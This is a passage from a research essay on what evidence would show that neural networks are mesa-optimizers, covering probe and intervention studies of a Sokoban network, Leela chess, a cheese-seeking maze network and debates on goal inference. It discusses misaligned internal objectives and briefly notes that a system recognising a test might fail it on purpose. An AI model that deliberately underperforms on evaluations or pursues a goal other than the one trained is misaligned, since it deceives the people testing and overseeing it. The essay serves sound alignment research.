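Knowing the mechanism can also show why a network fails. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag levels where the player has to take boxes through a series of long lanes. To run the network on large boards, they replaced its output stage with probes that read the next move. The network solved every zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed all the larger ones, no matter how many extra steps it had. Because more computation made no difference, a tester might conclude that the network had learned only rules for small boards.

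*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives another explanation, which is that activation fades as a route gets longer. In a simplified model, each extension keeps a fraction w of the activation, so after n squares the fraction left is

wⁿ

If w is 0.85, only about 9% of the signal is left after 15 squares. Multiplying w by 1.2 gives 1.02, so the signal no longer fades. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the signal in this simplified calculation would grow to almost 14 times its original strength after 15 squares. In the real network, a factor of 1.4 could leave the plan stuck in a loop, with chaotic activations elsewhere.

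The successful repair is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted from the weights what would fix the failure. It also shows that testing a system with more computation can detect a search that runs out of time, but not one whose signal is too weak to cover the distance.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

Different findings count against different alternatives to search. The table lists what each finding excludes and what it leaves open, assuming that suitable controls support it.

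| Evidence | Hypothesis it excludes | Hypothesis it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads future moves better from the activations than from the board | The probe works out the moves itself | The network does not use the information |
| Editing the plan changes later moves as predicted, and random edits do so less often | The plan is only a by-product | A rule picks one route from the layout, or the network follows a single line |
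| Several alternatives are active at once and compete | The network follows only one line | A fixed preference settles the competition |
| Changing the scores of the alternatives changes the choice | A fixed preference settles the competition | The scores depend on superficial features, not on where each line leads |
| A plan weakens because of an obstacle further along it | The network never checks where a plan leads | The network has learned corrections for a few familiar obstacles |
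| The same mechanism works on new layouts and larger boards | The network has stored solutions or corrections for familiar layouts | The network makes other decisions by other methods |

Decodable plans are the weakest evidence in the table, because we can learn little from a good probe score about how a network arrived at its plan or how good the plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for box pushes on the ResNet and reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the recurrent network. Yet the ResNet has to compute its plan afresh before every move and solves far fewer medium and hard levels.

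Edits to a network's activations come closer to showing look-ahead, but a heuristic that recognises a layout and activates an entire route could produce the same results. In Sokoban, the results on competing routes and on walls count against that heuristic. For the chess network Leela, nobody has found internal scores that it uses to choose between candidate lines. In transformers trained on graph problems, researchers identified the same set-merging method at depths absent from training, which is unusually good evidence that the method extends beyond the training cases.

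The recurrent network's mechanism works beyond its training levels, but it does not solve Sokoban in general. With probes in place of its output stage, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. Some were three to four times as large in area and number of boxes. It solved only 221 of 486 levels from the same outside collections that were no larger than its training levels.

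A network could also pass every test in the table and still play a move other than the winner of the competition, as Leela does when later layers override the right move. A claim about behaviour therefore needs evidence that the winner determines which move the network plays in the cases the claim covers.

### False positives

A probe can find information that has little effect on what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues compared how well four probes predicted the future with how often edits based on those probes changed the network's behaviour as intended.

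| What the probe predicts | F1 | Successful edits, all cases | Successful edits, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicts the next box fairly well, but editing the activations it uses hardly changes the network's moves. The network may compute the next box without using it to choose a move, or the probe may rely on activations that only correlate with the ones that control the move.

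A very accurate probe can also be misleading. One probe trained on the whole hidden state explained 98–99.7% of the variation in the network's own estimate of its future reward. Because each step has a cost, the reward depends almost entirely on how many steps remain, and the researchers think the probe was probably just counting the squares the player would visit. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network evaluates competing plans. When the researchers trained probes on single squares and inspected the results, they could not find separate values for different plans.

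Interventions produce false positives when they change behavior only by disrupting the network. In the experiment by Bush and colleagues, random vectors sent the player along the long route in about 30% of levels. Without that control, an edit with a 35% success rate would have looked meaningful. Results also varied widely between random vectors, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so testing only one would not have been enough.

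*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* replaced the network's whole hidden state with its average at the start of each step, and the network could no longer solve any level. This shows only that the network needs its hidden state, as many heuristics would too. The paper also reports a gentler, more informative ablation, which erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

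### False negatives

Researchers can also miss a mechanism that is there. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had found no values for individual plans, and the number of extra steps a level required did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. However, they noted that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

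The later study of the same network found competing routes after all. The strength of each route served as its score, and the weights between directions compared the routes. A probe for a separate number attached to each plan would miss both. The mismatch with A* was weak evidence too, because a network that extends several routes in parallel need not take more time whenever A* has more positions to examine.

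In many channels, the activation for a square sits one or two squares away from the matching place on the grid, so a probe that reads only the matching place could miss some of the information. An earlier probe result also made the network seem less dependent on its plan for the player's own movements than it is. Editing that plan with a probe worked in at most 20.7% of cases, whereas editing the path channels directly worked in 53.2%. The researchers add that these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and that the test also included cases where the player was pushing one.

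A failure to find a mechanism therefore needs the same treatment as a failed trap. Suppose, for illustration, that a method detects a comparison of plans in 40% of the networks that contain one and wrongly reports one in 5% of those that don't. A positive result then favours a comparison by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8 to 1. A negative result favours its absence by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. Researchers can raise the second ratio by first trying their method on a network known to contain the mechanism.

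### Foraging in an open environment

Sokoban is a small world with exact rules, and the agent can see all of it. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tried to combine behavioural and internal evidence in a more open environment called *ForageWorld*. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, but it sees only a window of 9 by 11. Food in one place runs out for a while, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Every episode uses a new arena.

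The recurrent agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches they had already found, often by direct routes. To study how agents chose between patches, the researchers looked at where an agent was heading 50 steps before it ate and fitted a statistical model to the history of each patch. The agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those associated with predators. An agent without recurrence did much worse, which supports the view that memory matters.

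None of this requires search. An agent could score each remembered patch for food and danger and head for the one with the highest score, without working out what would happen on the way or after it arrived. The statistical model would show the same preferences whether or not the agent searched.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future from its hidden state. They trained each decoder on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest, with the average displacement as a baseline. This guards against some errors, but future position is easier to predict than a future push in Sokoban. If an agent keeps walking in the same direction, a decoder can use its current heading to predict where it will be in 20 steps, even if the agent has no plan. A stricter baseline would give the decoder the agent's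 recent path and heading.

In some experiments the researchers also trained the network to report its own position, which makes location easier to read from the hidden state. This training improved performance in large arenas but not in small ones, so the information seems to help with long-distance navigation. But it also means a decoder may find a map partly because the researchers trained the network to build one. Their published methods include decoding future positions and removing the memory module, but not editing a decoded destination to see whether the agent goes to the new one. That kind of test showed that Sokoban networks act on their plans.

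## What more does a claim of mesa-optimization need?

A network that makes plans and acts on them, as the Sokoban network does, is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, it also has to represent an objective and search for outputs that score well on it. A useful claim of mesa-optimization therefore has three conditions, and a claim that the network is misaligned adds a fourth:

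1. *Search.* The network chooses by comparing where several candidate lines of action lead.
2. *Internal objective.* Something represented inside the network supplies the standard for that comparison.
3. *New situations.* The objective explains what the network does in situations unlike those in training.
4. *Misalignment.* The objective differs from the one that training rewarded.

The claim helps predict what the network will do next only if the third condition is met, although the definition does not require it.

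These conditions are easier to check in a system built from separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of PlaNet, which chooses actions using three learned models. One represents the current state, another predicts the next state and the third predicts reward, so researchers can examine the third to learn the objective. The paper points out that a single network could also plan towards a goal, if training led it to encode the goal, its predictions and its plans in its weights and activations. Researchers would then have to find where the network encodes the objective before they could examine it.

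### Bad planning or a different goal?

Trap tests can give some evidence for the first condition but very little for the second, because a move is a mistake only in relation to a goal. When White's queen takes the defended knight (move A), White ends up 6 points down. The tester calls this a blunder, assuming the player is trying to win material. The table adds a player who is trying to lose material. Black is assumed to always take the queen.

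| Goal | Looks one ply ahead | Looks two plies ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Win material | A (+3 rather than +1) | B (+1 rather than −6) |
| Lose material | B (+1 rather than +3) | A (−6 rather than +1) |

A player who falls into the trap may be a poor planner with the intended goal or a better planner with the opposite goal. A system that can recognise a test might also fail it on purpose, so failure is weakest as evidence about the most worrying systems.

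More positions would soon tell these four players apart, but only because the table allows just four. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without such a restriction, even complete knowledge of behaviour does not reveal the goal. They were writing about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe a *planner* p as a function that takes a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and produces a policy π, which says what the agent does in each state:

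p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is.

An obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. In any reasonable programming language, three contrived pairs are always close to the simplest possible:

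- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Each requires only a description of π and a few extra lines of code. No other explanation can be much shorter, because it must also contain enough information to produce π. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with both the goal and the planner reversed. For example, a two-ply search that always picks the best move for winning material makes the same moves as one that always picks the worst move for losing material.

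Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals an agent is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Testers make such an assumption when they suppose that a chess network is trying to win. This is usually sensible, since training rewarded good chess, but it cannot support a claim about misalignment, where the network's goal is what needs to be established.

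The best reply is that this result applies only to evidence from behaviour. A planner that ignores its goal runs a different computation from a search, so internal evidence can rule it out. Once only a few candidate goals remain, behavioural tests become useful again, because testers can choose situations where those goals lead to different actions. For example, the maze with blue doors and red objects separates "reach a door" from "reach something red". However, a network's parts are not labelled, so researchers still have to show that one part holds the goal and another does the planning.

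### Changing the objective

One way to show that a network's search works from an internal objective is to replace the supposed objective R with R′ and leave everything else alone. If R is the objective, the network's policy should change from p(R) to p(R′), and it should pursue the new goal about as skilfully as the old one. If the edited part was not the objective, the edit might have no effect or make the network play badly.

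Traps are more useful here than in ordinary tests because the tester can design them for the new goal. Suppose researchers find where a chess network represents the value of a queen and reduce it from 9 points to 1. Capturing the defended knight with the queen now gains 3 points and loses 1, so a two-ply search should switch from B to A. The change also creates new traps. Capturing a defended queen with a rook used to gain 9 points and lose 5, but now it gains 1 and loses 5. The network would have learned to make that capture in ordinary chess, so if it avoided the capture now, learned habits would be unlikely to explain why.

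*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment like this on a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

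The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network have activations that follow the position of the cheese. They then set one of the 32,768 activations at that point, located in one of these 11 channels, to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

They replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze to check what the channels represent. They recorded the most probable move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. This move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though other features of the maze seem to have some influence.

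The edits gave only partial control. To measure it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the edited network was to go straight to each square. For a route of n steps, where pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even with a score of 0.7, the network would complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

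This is good evidence that the network represents a target and acts on it, but it does not establish mesa-optimization. A network could respond to the edit by following a rule such as "move towards the active square", without comparing routes. The edit may also have changed the network's information rather than its goal. A mouse that is misled about where the cheese is will go to the wrong corner, but it still wants cheese. A clearer test of the goal would make the network look for something other than cheese while its information about the maze stayed the same.

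### How do the Sokoban and chess networks compare?

Taufeeque and colleagues presented their Sokoban network as an example of planning and hoped that others would work out its goal. The later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, makes the much stronger claim that the network proves agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

The claim depends on treating the strength of a route as a value, like the Q-values that a search assigns to moves. A route's strength reflects whether it leads to a target or an obstacle, and the network uses that strength to choose between routes. This is a reasonable case for a simple internal objective, at least when the network chooses a route for a single box.

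The paper acknowledges that the comparison with Q-values is imperfect. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step. If each square takes one step, a 13-square route should score 0.6 points less than a 7-square route, but the route strengths include no such penalty. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers could make the network take the longer one by giving it a head start. The weights that settle the competition between directions are also biased towards some directions.

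The missing penalty could come from a difference in the network's goal or a flaw in its planning. Perhaps the goal is to put boxes on targets, however long it takes, and the planner happens to find short routes first, or perhaps the goal is to put them there quickly and the planner estimates length badly. The head-start experiment fits the first explanation slightly better, but a bad enough planner would also take the longer route. So the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified can remain even when researchers understand much of the mechanism. It matters little in practice here, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the difference benign.

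A test that changes the objective would provide stronger evidence. The main interventions by Bush and colleagues and in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* change the network's routes or its next move, not the standard it uses to compare routes. Eight of the network's channels mostly represent the positions of targets. Researchers could activate one of these at an empty square and see whether the network plans to push a box there. But, as with the cheese, this might change only the network's information about the level. A stricter test would alter the weights that start routes at targets so that they start routes at some other feature instead. If the network then found routes around obstacles to reach that feature, it would be using the same planning machinery for a new goal.

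Some evidence suggests that the network's planning carries over to new situations. Bush and colleagues show it forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, with walls that appear or disappear, and with no player. These are individual examples, however, and the network fails most levels much larger than those it trained on. At least some of those failures occur because the signal fades along long routes, which is a planning fault and not evidence of another goal.

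The case for Leela is weaker, because the evidence supports look-ahead but does not yet establish search. Leela's value output, which estimates the result of the game, is a possible internal objective, but nobody has shown that the network uses it to compare lines of play within a single pass. In nearly all the forgotten puzzles, the network plays a move that leads to a position its own value output rates lower.

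| Condition | Leela | Sokoban network | Maze network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Disputed; evidence of look-ahead only | Met for a single box's route; unclear for the order of boxes | Not established |
| Internal objective | Not established | Plausible but disputed; no test that changes the objective | Represents a target, but not known to use it in a search |
| Explains new situations | Untested | Partly | Partly; the goal varies with the maze |
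| Differs from training | Untested | Perhaps, in ignoring the cost of steps | Behaviour suggests so |

### Does the search have to be clean?

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that neural networks are unlikely to contain a separate search module, at least if they pass their input through the layers only once. Such a network can perform only a fixed number of steps. If each layer ran one step of Monte Carlo tree search, the network would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for good heuristics. It would also have to relearn the step in every layer, which wastes space. The post therefore predicts that networks will learn a messy mixture of heuristics and partial search that gradually improves as they become more capable. On this view, current language models already do some mesa-optimization, and there is no clear point at which it begins.

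To back this up, the post predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems, such as the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit), will not learn the standard algorithms that solve them by repeating one procedure. It makes the same prediction for networks that solve mazes or play chess. It also predicts that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although MCTS can play both.

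The evidence so far is mixed. Leela fits the description well, since it has partial look-ahead and features that resemble stored tactics. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs fit it less well, because they repeat the same set-merging operation from layer to layer. The Sokoban network also repeats a procedure, but it is recurrent and reuses its weights at every tick. The post acknowledges that its arguments may not apply to such networks.

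Some transformers may also run an optimization procedure when they learn from examples in their input. In the comments on the post, one participant considered this an initial hypothesis, not yet a finding. Another replied that transformers had learned from such examples about as well as a small network trained for 5,000 steps, and argued that simple heuristics could not explain the result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* says that Oswald and colleagues (2023) called transformers mesa-optimizers on similar grounds, but argues that fitting a line to data is not agentic behaviour.

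The objection is right that search need not be a separate module, and none of the four conditions requires one. Researchers can ask how many alternatives a network compares for a particular decision, how far it follows them and whether changing their scores changes its choice, and the answers can be matters of degree. But the definition needs some minimum, or almost any network would qualify. The post notes that someone could call an attention layer a search because it scans many inputs and weights them differently.

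### Can a network be dangerous without searching?

*Malign generalization without internal search* argues that a network can competently pursue the wrong goal without searching. Its example is a spacecraft that learns to land in an environment where every landing pad is red. The craft follows three rules. If the red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. If the landing pad were blue and a crater were red, the craft would steer skilfully into the crater.

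These rules compare no alternatives and contain no explicit objective, but they produce a result like that of the agent that searches for red things in a maze with blue doors. Proving that a network does not search would therefore not show that it is safe. The cheese network shows that real networks can fail in this way, whether or not they search. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether it would reach the cheese, and their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The network might be switching between rules, or it might be switching between objectives and searching for ways to achieve them.

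Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "mesa-optimizer", replied in the comments that if an agent switches between cases and then searches for a good action, we can treat it as an optimizer whose objective depends on the case. He also thought a system would still need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

The second reply is stronger. Fixed rules can take a craft to the wrong place, but a search can find new ways to get there when something blocks the old route. The post answers that a more capable agent could choose between complicated subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Another commenter pointed out that finding that route involves search, so the example does not show that an agent without search could be highly capable. But it shows that the fault can lie in how an agent chooses between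 its searches, which researchers would miss if they checked only each search's objective.

Nobody in the exchange tested how capable an agent without search could become, so the dispute remains open. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* recommends avoiding the dispute by speaking of "malign generalization" instead of mesa-optimizers, whether or not the system searches. A commenter on that post suggested keeping the term "mesa-optimizer" but applying it to any network that we can interpret as having goals, with or without search. That definition would include the spacecraft. But if we based the interpretation on behaviour alone, we again could not separate the goal from the planner.

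### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well an observer's model fits a system. One existing behavioural measure scores how well we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is optimizing for a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse on a grid where every path ends in a black hole. Wandering at random is then a perfect way to reach the black hole, and whether that counts as pursuing a goal depends on how the observer sets up the model. Even an ordinary mouse's goal is hard to identify, since it might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry.

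They do not think looking inside a system solves the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and tried to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The predictions were no better than chance.

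That experiment is weak evidence against the methods researchers used on the maze and Sokoban networks. Rajcic and Søgaard looked for a pattern in the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas the maze and Sokoban researchers changed activations inside one network and observed the effect. Where the maze network goes after such a change, to the cheese or to the edited square, does not depend on the observer's idea of a goal, even if calling either place its "goal" does.

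Describing a goal precisely enough is a harder problem, because however many tests a network passes, someone can always propose a more specific goal that fits them all. A claim of mesa-optimization should therefore name the alternatives that the tests have ruled out, such as reaching the corner rather than the cheese, and leave finer distinctions open. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, which could reveal harmful behaviour without anyone having to identify a goal. But simulations alone could not show whether that behaviour came from bad planning or from a different objective.
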